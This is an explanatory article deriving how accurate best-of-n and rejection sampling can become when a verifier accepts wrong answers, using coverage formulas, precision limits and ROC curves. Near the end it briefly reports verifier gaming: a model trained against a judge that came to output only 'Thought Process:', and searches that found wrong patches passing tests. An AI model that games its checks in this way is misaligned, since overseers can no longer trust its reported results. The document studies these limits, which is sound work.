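# How accurate best-of-n sampling can become when the verifier accepts wrong answers

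## Repeated sampling, verifiers and their error rates

Repeated sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. Language models generate text partly at random, so fifty attempts at a problem can include a right answer even when the first attempt was wrong. The user draws many answers from the model, called the generator, and uses a checking procedure, called the verifier, to choose which one to submit. The verifier has no access to the true answer. It may be a list of unit tests that run a candidate program on a few inputs, a second language model acting as judge, a reward model (a network that gives each answer a score), or a plain vote among the answers. In best-of-n, the user draws a fixed number n of samples and submits the one the verifier rates highest, breaking ties at random. In rejection sampling, the user draws samples until the verifier accepts one, then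 submits it.

Producing a right answer is much easier than picking it out from the other attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compares the two on MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems, using 2024 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released that year. Given enough attempts, the model produces at least one right answer on 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its attempts stays near 43%. So on more than half of the problems, the model produces a right answer that the vote doesn't select.

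### Coverage

The solve rate, p, is the probability that one sample on a given problem is correct. A sample misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage is the probability that at least one of them is correct:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a solve rate p of 5%, ten samples give a coverage of 40% and a hundred give 99.4%. The method is appealing mainly because coverage approaches 100% as n grows on any problem where p is above zero.

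For a whole benchmark, coverage is the average of this quantity over the problems, so it has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on MATH problems. Putting 27% into the formula gives 96% coverage at ten samples, but Iyengar gets 61% by using each problem's own solve rate. The coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

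Work on code usually calls coverage pass@k, where k is the number of samples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it to score Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. They pointed out that pass@k describes the result when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the sample. With 100 samples per problem, a fine-tuned Codex wrote at least one program that passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, solved 44.5%.

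Chen and colleagues also showed how to estimate coverage from data. Plugging an observed solve rate into the formula underestimates coverage on average. Their estimator is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the probability that k samples, picked without replacement from the N in hand, include at least one of the c correct ones. With 2 correct samples out of 10 and k = 5, it gives 78%, compared with 67% for the plug-in method.

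Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew many more samples, 10,000 per problem on four of their five mathematics and coding tasks. Coverage kept rising, often following an approximate power law. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

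Where there was no automatic check, selection accuracy did not keep up with coverage. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted by reward-model scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting lags because it picks the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the generator gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

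### Four numbers from one table

Suppose a generator with a 20% solve rate on a problem produces 1,000 samples, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The rows give the verifier's true and false positive rates. The true positive rate, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, which is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, which is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The first column shows the accepted answers, which are the ones the user gets. Precision is the share of these that are correct, 180 out of 260, or 69%. The false discovery rate is the share that are wrong, 31%.

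Precision can be calculated from the solve rate and the likelihood ratio, t divided by f. Before the check, the odds that a sample is correct are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Acceptance multiplies these odds by 90/10 = 9, giving 9 to 4, which is a precision of 9/13. On a harder problem with a solve rate of 2%, the same verifier, with t and f unchanged, would accept 18 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 16%. Precision on a single problem matters because accuracy approaches it as the number of samples grows, as derived in the next section.

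Real verifiers can be far weaker than the hypothetical one. Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.8.

Published verifier scores need care when used in calculations. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of verifiers for language-model agents, uses as its main metric the true positive rate plus the true negative rate (the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects) minus 100. When every verdict is valid, this equals t − f in percentage points. A verifier with t = 90% and f = 10% scores 80, and so does one with t = 81% and f = 1%. At a solve rate of 20%, the first has a precision of 69% and the second 95%. The benchmark also gives no credit for crashes and time-outs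 but includes them in the denominator, so 100 minus the true negative rate can overstate f.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Papers on this subject use "false positive rate" to mean either the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts or the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table above, the first is 10% and the second is 31%.

A single paper may use "false-positive rate" in both senses. In its setup, *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect solution. But the "false-positive rates" of 28%, 35% and 49% in its results are the shares of accepted solutions that human experts found to be wrong, on problems that needed progressively more attempts.

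Confusing the two rates can even reverse a trend. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates, measured as a share of accepted programs. Iyengar reuses the paper's HumanEval samples but measures false positives as a share of wrong programs, finds that the rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and presents this as a replication. Both findings can hold at once. For example, if a verifier accepts every correct answer, then out of 1,000 samples from a weak generator with p = 10% and f = 3%, it accepts 100 correct and 27 wrong, so 21% of accepted answers are wrong (the false discovery rate). For a strong generator with p = 90% and f = 30%, it accepts 900 correct and 30 wrong, so the false discovery rate is only 3% even though f is ten times higher.

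From here on, "false positive rate" means only f, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and "false discovery rate" means the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A published rate can be used as f only if its denominator is the number of wrong answers. This needs to be checked for figures such as the fall from 62% to 4% that *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports for its improved test suites.

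### Scores, verdicts and abstention

Unit tests usually give a verdict, pass or fail. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the user submits the answer with the highest score. A threshold turns scores into verdicts, and each threshold has its own t and f (the ROC curve plots these pairs). A majority vote has no fixed t and f for a single answer, because it scores an answer by how many other samples agree with it. The plateau on MATH is therefore a failure of selection in general, and we can't infer a false positive rate from it.

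A system that relies on verdicts can abstain when the verifier rejects every sample. Abstentions count as failures in accuracy but are excluded from precision. With a single sample in the table above, the system submits an answer 26% of the time, with 69% precision and 18% accuracy. That accuracy is below the 20% it would have without a verifier, because the verifier rejected some correct answers and there was no second sample to submit instead. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-Bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues. With one attempt per issue, filtering through a language-model verifier cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

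### The independence assumption

All of the formulas assume that samples on one problem are independent once p, t and f for that problem are known. This means that whether one sample is correct, and whether the verifier accepts it, doesn't help predict either outcome for the next sample. Plain repeated sampling comes close to meeting this assumption by construction. Brown and colleagues, for instance, generated every attempt separately from the same prompt with the same settings.

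The assumption requires independence only between attempts at the same problem. Across a benchmark, one failure is evidence that the problem is hard and that the next attempt will fail too, which is how 96% became 61% in the MATH example. The assumption can still hold when a test suite has a gap. If no test uses an empty list, programs that fail only on empty lists will always pass, and the problem has a high f. The assumption fails when the generator sees its earlier attempts and revises them, or when one faulty test environment spoils a whole batch of verdicts.

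### How anyone measures a false positive

Counting the wrong answers a verifier accepts requires a more reliable way to judge correctness. For mathematics, a reference answer is enough. For code, the usual method is to run two checks on the same programs, treating the weaker one as the verifier and the stricter one as ground truth.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built the strict check for HumanEval. The original averages 9.6 tests per problem, and their extension, HumanEval+, averages 764.1. They had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs, automatically mutated those into many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. MBPP+ does the same for MBPP, a set of short crowd-sourced Python problems with three tests each, and extends its tests 35-fold according to EvalPlus' *Benchmarks*.

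One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an open code model, wrote `return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]`. This selects the right numbers, but `int` removes their decimals, so 0.5 and 2.5 become 0 and 2, and 0 is not positive. Stroebl and colleagues, who give this example, explain that the program passed the original tests because they contained only integers, and that the extended tests caught the bug by using decimal numbers. Rerunning the original tests would never expose it.

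The paired suites yield all the quantities in the table. GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. According to Liu and colleagues, 88.4% passed the original tests and 76.2% passed HumanEval+, which works out at 145 and 125 programs. HumanEval+ keeps the original tests and adds to them, so the verifier rejects no program that the strict check calls correct, and t is 100% by design. Twenty wrong programs got through. They make up 14% of the 145 accepted programs and 51% of the 39 wrong ones. (These figures pool all the problems, and f may differ a great deal from one problem to the next.)

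If the same test suite both selects answers and defines which are correct, f is zero by definition and accuracy equals coverage. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite was measured this way, as the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the tests that defined success. This treatment can be justified for a formal proof checker such as Lean, because any proof it accepts is valid, but not for a handful of unit tests, which incorrect code can pass.

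The strict check also makes mistakes. The measured f is too low if the check passes wrong programs and too high if it rejects correct ones. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because a pair of brackets was missing. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ problems on which every program that passed the short tests failed the long ones, regardless of which model wrote it. They traced most of these cases to a comparison function that raised errors on very large numbers. If they had kept the problems, correct programs could have been counted as false positives.

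## Deriving the accuracy limit for a single problem

Suppose we know the solve rate p on one problem and the verifier's true and false positive rates, t and f. A few lines of algebra then give both the accuracy after any number of samples and the accuracy limit, which is the probability of submitting a correct answer as the number of samples grows without bound.

### Accuracy after n samples

The generator writes a correct answer with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t. A sample is therefore both correct and accepted with probability

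a = tp

Wrong answers get through with probability f(1 − p). Adding this to a gives the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, right or wrong:

s = tp + f(1 − p)

For rejection sampling to end with a correct answer on attempt j, the verifier must reject the first j − 1 samples and then accept a correct one. If the samples are independent, this has probability (1 − s)^(j−1) × a. Adding up the attempts from 1 to n gives a geometric series:

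accuracy after n samples = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(n−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n)

The first factor, a/s, is the probability that an accepted answer is correct. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the n samples, given by the coverage formula with s in place of p. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) sums the same series for wrong answers and finds that an agent that retries until an answer is accepted will return a wrong one with probability b/s, where b = f(1 − p).

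Iyengar proves that the formula also holds for best-of-n, which here means picking at random among the accepted samples. The proof gives every sample an imaginary arrival time, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The order of arrival has nothing to do with which samples are correct or accepted, so taking the earliest accepted sample is the same as taking one at random. Consider a sample that arrives at time u. It is correct and accepted with probability a. Each of the other n − 1 samples is accepted and earlier with probability su, so none of them beats it with probability (1 − su)^(n−1). Averaging over u and adding up the n samples gives

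∫₀¹ n a (1 − su)^(n−1) du = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n)

Best-of-n and rejection sampling with a cap of n attempts are therefore equally accurate, but rejection sampling needs fewer attempts on average because it stops at the first acceptance. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives this average as (1 − (1 − s)^n)/s, which is never more than 1/s. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance kept the success rate about the same and saved 5–25% of the budget.

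The formula counts an abstention as a failure. Some systems submit an answer even when the verifier rejects every sample. If they submit the last sample drawn, accuracy increases by p(1 − t)(1 − s)^(n−1), the probability that the verifier rejects all n samples and the last one is correct. With one sample, this extra term raises accuracy to p. As n grows, the term goes to zero, so the limit is the same.

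### The limit is the verifier's precision

As n grows, (1 − s)^n shrinks towards zero (provided s is above zero) and accuracy rises to

limit = a/s = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

By Bayes' rule, this is the verifier's precision on the problem. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for rejection sampling. Stroebl and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out the consequence that resampling cannot lower the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, so that probability caps accuracy regardless of the compute budget.

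More samples help only by making abstention rarer. Precision stays at a/s however many are drawn, because an answer that the verifier accepts on the first attempt is just as likely to be right as one it accepts on the hundredth attempt at the same problem. This is consistent with the experiment by Rao and colleagues, in which the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rose with the number of attempts needed, because they compared different problems, and the ones that need many attempts tend to have lower solve rates.

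Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on 144 generator-verifier pairs drawn from 12 open models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They predicted the improvement from rejection sampling as precision minus single-attempt accuracy, then ran the procedure with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted and measured improvements were considerably more correlated at ten attempts than at three, as we'd expect if the prediction describes a limit.

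It's often easier to work with odds. The likelihood-ratio rule from the previous section gives

limiting odds = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Aksu proves this rule as a "verification odds law". If t equals f, the verifier's verdict carries no information and the limit is p, so unlimited sampling is no more accurate than a single attempt. If t is below f, unlimited sampling is less accurate than a single attempt.

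The odds form also shows how much a verifier can add to accuracy. If R = t/f, the gap between the limit and the solve rate p is largest when p = 1/(1 + √R), where it equals (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). For the pooled language-model judges on MATH-500, R was about 1.8. A judge with that ratio can add at most 15 percentage points on any one problem, however many samples the user draws. With R = 18, the maximum is 62 points.

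### Two worked examples

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, then R = 18. For a problem with a solve rate of 20%, a = 0.18, s = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, and the limit is 0.18/0.22, or 82%.

| Samples | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Abstains | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% | 20% |
| 5 | 58% | 13% | 29% | 67% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 89% |
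| 20 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 99% |
| Limit | 82% | 18% | 0% | 100% |

The ratio of correct to wrong submissions is 9 to 2 in every row, apart from rounding. Drawing more samples only turns abstentions into correct and wrong submissions in that same ratio. By 20 samples almost no abstentions remain, and accuracy stays 18 points below coverage.

If the solve rate falls to 1% with the same verifier, the odds before checking are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives 2 to 11, which is an accuracy limit of 15%. After 100 samples, coverage is only 63%, but accuracy has already reached its limit. Taking 1,000 samples would raise coverage to nearly 100% without changing accuracy. *NOVA* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model of AI-driven discovery. If the false positive rate stays fixed while new valid results become rarer, invalid results eventually make up most of what the verifier accepts.

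The extreme case is a problem that the generator never solves. With p = 0 and f above zero, every answer the verifier accepts is wrong, and given enough samples it will accept one. At f = 5%, the system submits a wrong answer 5% of the time with one sample, 64% of the time with 20 and 99% of the time with 100. Accuracy is zero throughout, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show abstentions turning into wrong answers.

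### What false negatives cost

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, then s = a and the limit is 100% for any p and t above zero. False negatives then only increase the number of samples needed. Rejection sampling takes 1/(tp) attempts on average, so rejecting half of the correct answers doubles the average number of attempts compared with accepting all of them.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, cites a rule-based checker that came close to this case. On MATH-500, it rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. At a solve rate of 20%, errors like these would raise the average number of attempts from 5 to 5.6. The checker compares answers with a key, however, so it can't help a user who doesn't have the answer.

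False negatives lower the limit when f is above zero, because the limit depends on the ratio of t to f. In the first worked example, halving t from 90% to 45% while f stays the same halves R to 9 and lowers the limit from 82% to 69%.

If the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, then t = 0 and accuracy is zero at any number of samples. Stroebl and colleagues raise this possibility but say it is unclear whether it occurs in practice. Some of the evidence Gupta and Joshi collect suggests that it does. A checker that compares strings may not recognise 0.5 as equal to 1/2, so a generator that always writes the decimal would never pass. They also cite an audit of coding environments in which a language model wrote tests to repair weak ones. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference patch, which is the known correct solution. Such tests may well reject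 every other correct solution too.

It is also hard to be sure that f is zero. Lean accepts only valid proofs, but a person or program first has to translate the problem into a formal statement. If the translation is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for a system that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them.

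### The false positive rate needed for a given limit

A user with a target in mind can turn the formula around. To reach a limit L, the false positive rate can be at most

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − L)/L

With t = 90%, this gives:

| Solve rate | Highest f for a 50% limit | For a 90% limit | For a 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0.23% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.53% | 0.05% |
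| 1% | 0.9% | 0.10% | 0.009% |

In the two worked examples, a 90% limit requires f to be at most 2.5% at a solve rate of 20% and about 0.1% at a solve rate of 1%. On hard problems, the highest allowable f is roughly proportional to p, so a problem with a tenth of the solve rate needs a verifier with about a tenth of the false acceptance rate. This is a difficulty for repeated sampling because people most want to use it on hard problems.

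Measured rates are often far from these. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier on MATH-500 that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its likelihood ratio is about 2.5, which limits accuracy to 38% on a problem the generator solves 20% of the time, and to 2.5% on one it solves 1% of the time. For the limit to reach 90%, the generator would already have to solve the problem 78% of the time.

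They also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Although it produces many more false negatives, its likelihood ratio is about 30, and the corresponding limits are 88% and 23%. It's a much better verifier for a user who can generate the extra samples. However, the researchers who tested it made the wrong answers by artificially corrupting text, and a generator's own mistakes could be harder to catch. All of these rates are averages over many problems, so they give only a rough idea of the limit for any particular one.

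### How fast accuracy approaches the limit

After n samples, accuracy is below its limit by (a/s)(1 − s)^n, so each further sample multiplies the shortfall by 1 − s. In the first worked example, s is 22% and accuracy reaches 99% of its limit after 19 samples. In the second, s is 5.85% and this takes 77 samples. Coverage at a solve rate of 1% takes 459 samples to reach 99%. Accuracy levels off earlier because false acceptances make abstention rare long before a correct answer is likely to turn up.

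Since s is a weighted average of t and f, it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Iyengar uses this to show, without knowing p, that the shortfall is at most the limit times (1 − min(t, f))^n. If f is 5% and t is higher, 90 samples are enough to get within 1% of the limit on any problem, however hard. So an accuracy curve may flatten just because the verifier has accepted an answer in nearly every run, not because the generator has stopped producing correct ones.

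With few samples, false positives matter much less. An imaginary verifier with the same t that never accepts a wrong answer would have an accuracy of 1 − (1 − tp)^n, and Iyengar proves that the real verifier's accuracy is at most nf lower. In the proof, both verifiers judge the same samples, with the same arrival times and the same verdicts on correct answers. Their submissions can differ only if the real verifier accepts at least one wrong answer, which has probability at most nf(1 − p) ≤ nf.

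With f = 0.1% and 20 samples, false positives therefore lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The bound is loose at higher values of f. In the first worked example, the bound with five samples is 25 points, but the actual loss is 5 (58% instead of 63%). With 20 samples, the bound is 100 points, which no loss could exceed anyway, and the actual loss is 17.

A trial with few samples per problem can mislead because verifiers with very different accuracy limits can perform almost equally well in it. With a single sample, accuracy is tp and doesn't depend on f, because a wrong answer counts as a failure whether or not the verifier accepts it. For example, suppose a problem has a solve rate of 20% and two verifiers both have t = 90%, but one has f = 0.1% and the other has f = 5%. With two samples their accuracies are 32.7% and 32.0%, but their limits are 99.6% and 82%.

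### If the samples are not independent

Separate draws from a fixed prompt are very nearly independent, as the derivation assumes. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed five sessions of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each MATH-500 problem. After accounting for the problem's difficulty, they estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem within a session at 0.0007.

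Samples are not independent if they all share something random. Suppose the user puts one randomly chosen hint in the prompt and draws every sample with it. Half of the hints are good and give a solve rate of 40%, and the rest are bad and give 0%. For the average solve rate of 20%, the formula with t = 90% and f = 5% would give a limit of 82%. The real limit is 92% with a good hint and zero with a bad one, which averages to 46%. Drawing a new hint for every sample would restore independence and bring the limit back to 82%. Bay and Yearick prove the matching result for coverage, which is also lower than the standard formula predicts when attempts share a hidden success rate.

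Iyengar warns that the formula doesn't model dependence such as duplicated answers. Repeats from independent draws aren't a problem, since the formula already weights each answer by how often the generator writes it. But the formula no longer holds if the user removes duplicates before choosing. Suppose the verifier always accepts the right answer, which makes up 20% of samples, and four different wrong answers, which together make up 4%. Choosing at random among the accepted samples gives an accuracy limit of 83%, while choosing at random among the five distinct answers gives 20%.

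### If the generator adapts to the verifier

Many systems show the generator its rejected attempts before it tries again. In those systems, p, t and f can change between attempts, so there's no single value of a/s for accuracy to approach.

Showing a model its earlier failures can lower its solve rate. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compares this approach with starting each attempt afresh in formal theorem proving, using 11 problems and up to 64 attempts per run. DeepSeek-Prover, a model trained to write proofs, succeeded in 75.3% of runs with fresh attempts and 24.5% when it saw its earlier failures, with or without the matching error messages. With another version of the history, which had mismatched error messages, it did about as well as with fresh attempts, so the harm depends on exactly what the prompt contains.

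The false positive rate can also rise, because feedback helps the generator find wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated search for incorrect patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could iterate. Training against a verifier can raise the rate further. In one experiment they cite, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock reasoning phrases, and the model being trained eventually output only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. If feedback or training raised f from 5% to 50% in the first worked example, the limit would drop from 82% to 31%.

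Replacing the generator can have a similar effect even without feedback. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the generators became stronger, so its f rose from 32% to 83%. A limit calculated for one generator shouldn't be applied to another without measuring the rates again.

For systems that do adapt, *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) replaces the formula with a statistical stopping rule. The rule uses a set of complete past runs in which a more reliable check has labelled every proposal as right or wrong. During a new run, it compares the verifier's recent scores with those that wrong proposals received at the same stage of the past runs, and it accepts a proposal only if the evidence is strong enough. If the system submits a single answer, this keeps the probability that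 the first acceptance is false below a level the user sets in advance. The attempts within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be independent and come from the same process as the new one. Because the rule may end a run without accepting anything, the guarantee limits wrong submissions but doesn't promise any particular accuracy.

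## Finding the limit when the verifier gives scores

Reward models and many judge models score each answer instead of accepting or rejecting it, so they have no single true or false positive rate to put into the accept/reject formula. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for both best-of-n and rejection sampling with a score threshold, accuracy on a given problem depends only on the solve rate and the verifier's ROC curve. The accuracy limit depends only on the corner of the curve that describes the very highest scores.

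### The ROC curve for one problem

To draw the curve, we need a set of scored answers to one problem and a reliable check of which ones are correct. Suppose 1,000 samples contain 200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. We start with a threshold above every score and lower it step by step. At each step, we plot the share of the 200 correct answers accepted against the share of the 800 wrong answers accepted. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the verifier rejects everything, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. T(F) is the true positive rate at the threshold that lets through a share F of the wrong answers.

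For example, a strict threshold might accept 40 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, which gives the point F = 1%, T = 20%. A looser threshold might accept 150 correct and 80 wrong, which gives F = 10%, T = 75%.

The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio for the score at that point. A slope of 8 means a correct answer is eight times as likely as a wrong one to get that score. If the slope never increases from left to right, the curve is concave, and a higher score is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one. The area under the curve, often reported as AUROC, is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one.

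### Rejection sampling at a threshold

With a fixed threshold, t = T(F) and f = F. If the user keeps drawing until an answer passes, the accept/reject formulas become

accuracy = T(F)p / (T(F)p + F(1 − p))

average samples = 1 / (T(F)p + F(1 − p))

In the example, the strict threshold gives an accuracy of 83% and takes 21 samples on average. The looser one gives 65% and takes 4.3. A user can therefore get higher accuracy by raising the threshold and drawing more samples, as long as the curve is concave. If it isn't, a stricter threshold can take more samples and give lower accuracy.

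### Accuracy of best-of-n

For best-of-n, it's easiest to work out the probability of submitting a wrong answer. Each of the n samples is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a wrong sample, let F be the share of all wrong answers that would outscore it. F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a random wrong answer is equally likely to have any rank among the wrong answers.

Another sample scores lower than this one in either of two cases. It can be wrong and rank further down, with probability (1 − p)(1 − F), or it can be correct and still score lower, with probability p(1 − T(F)). The total is

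ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

Our wrong answer wins if all n − 1 of the others score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(n−1). Averaging over F, adding up the n samples and subtracting from 1 gives Dorner and colleagues' formula:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) n ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF

If the verifier is perfect, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the scores are random, T(F) = F and accuracy stays at p for every n. With two samples, the formula simplifies to p² + 2p(1 − p) × A, where A is the area under T. Both answers are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). In that second case, A is the probability that the correct answer has the higher score.

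### Why only the highest scores matter in the end

As n grows, the winning score rises. With 1,000 samples, the winner typically comes from about the top 0.1% of the score distribution, and with a million samples, from about the top 0.0001%. Answers with lower scores almost never win, so it no longer matters how well the verifier separates the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

In the integral, ψ(F)^(n−1) shrinks to almost nothing unless F is about 1/n or smaller. If T(0) = 0 and the curve is smooth near the origin, T(F) is close to T′(0)F there, where T′(0) is the slope at the origin. Then ψ(F) is close to 1 − (T′(0)p + 1 − p)F, and the integral is close to 1/(n(T′(0)p + 1 − p)). The n cancels, which leaves

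limit = T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

The limit has the same formula as in the accept/reject case, with T′(0) in place of t/f. As the threshold rises, rejection sampling approaches the same limit, because T(F)/F approaches T′(0).

If T(0) is above zero, some correct answers outscore every wrong answer. The accuracy of best-of-n then approaches 100% as n grows, because the generator will eventually produce one of them. Rejection sampling reaches 100% accuracy with a finite average number of samples if the user sets the threshold just above the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

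Dorner and colleagues suggest that the same limit could apply to the accuracy of a generator trained to produce answers that pass the threshold, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. They prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible trained generator gives the same mix of answers as rejection sampling.

### Two verifiers with the same area and different limits

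The area under the curve is the usual summary of a scored verifier, but it doesn't determine the limit. Consider a problem with a solve rate of 20% and two verifiers:

- Verifier A has T = 1 − (1 − F)^8. A correct answer scores as well as the best of eight random wrong answers.
- Verifier B has T = F^(1/8). A wrong answer scores as badly as the worst of eight random correct answers.

Both curves are concave, and the area under each is 8/9. Best-of-2 accuracy is therefore 0.04 + 0.32 × 8/9 = 0.324 for both. With more samples, they separate:

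| Samples (average, for rejection sampling) | Best-of-n, A | Best-of-n, B | Rejection sampling, A | Rejection sampling, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% | 58% | 72% |
| 10 | 59% | 78% | 63% | 97% |
| 20 | 63% | 93% | 65% | >99% |
| 100 | 66% | >99% | 66% | >99% |
| Limit | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

Verifier A's curve has a slope of 8 at the origin, so its limit is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.8) = 0.667. Verifier B's curve is vertical at the origin. Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a finite slope, but the slope formula suggests a limit of 1.

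A result from Iyengar covers verifiers that give scores. Iyengar defines the local precision at a score as the share of answers with that score that are correct. Best-of-n accuracy is the average local precision at the winning score. If local precision settles to a single value as scores approach the top of their range, that value is the accuracy limit. If it keeps fluctuating all the way up, there may be no limit.

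Among answers that outscore all but 1% of wrong answers, local precision is 65% for verifier A and 64% for verifier B. At the top 0.1%, it is 67% for A and 93% for B. At the top 0.0001%, it is still 67% for A but above 99.9% for B. The verifiers differ greatly only at the highest scores, which few wrong answers reach, but this difference separates their limits by 33 points.

With rejection sampling at an average of two samples, verifier A reaches 39% accuracy and verifier B reaches 36%, even though A's limit is much lower. At that budget, the user only needs to filter out poor answers. Verifier A can reject 62% of wrong answers while keeping 98% of correct ones, whereas verifier B rejects 60% of wrong answers and keeps only 89% of correct ones. Early improvement depends on the top-right corner of the curve, where the threshold is loose, while the limit depends on the bottom-left corner.

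### Why rejection sampling does better on the same budget

Rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-n in every row of the table from two samples onwards, although rounding sometimes hides the difference. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n with the same average number of samples. Rejection sampling stops early when it finds a good answer and otherwise continues, while best-of-n always draws the same number of samples. With verifier B and an average of ten samples, rejection sampling reaches 97% accuracy, which is higher than the 89% coverage of exactly ten samples.

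This result differs from the one in the previous section, where best-of-n and capped rejection sampling were equally accurate given the same fixed verdicts and the same maximum number of samples. Here, the user can choose the threshold, rejection sampling has no cap, and the methods are compared at equal average compute.

Best-of-n still has practical advantages. The user knows the number of samples in advance and can generate them all in parallel. With rejection sampling, the user controls the number of samples only indirectly, by choosing a threshold, and one run may need many more than the average.

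### When the scores follow normal distributions

A common way to model a scored verifier is to assume that the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers are each normally distributed. The ROC curve is then T = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(F)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* gives this formula for medical tests. Here, a is the mean score of correct answers minus the mean score of wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and b is the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores divided by that of correct answers' scores.

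If the spreads are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, the limit is 100%. The likelihood ratio keeps growing with the score, so a high enough score is nearly conclusive evidence that an answer is correct.

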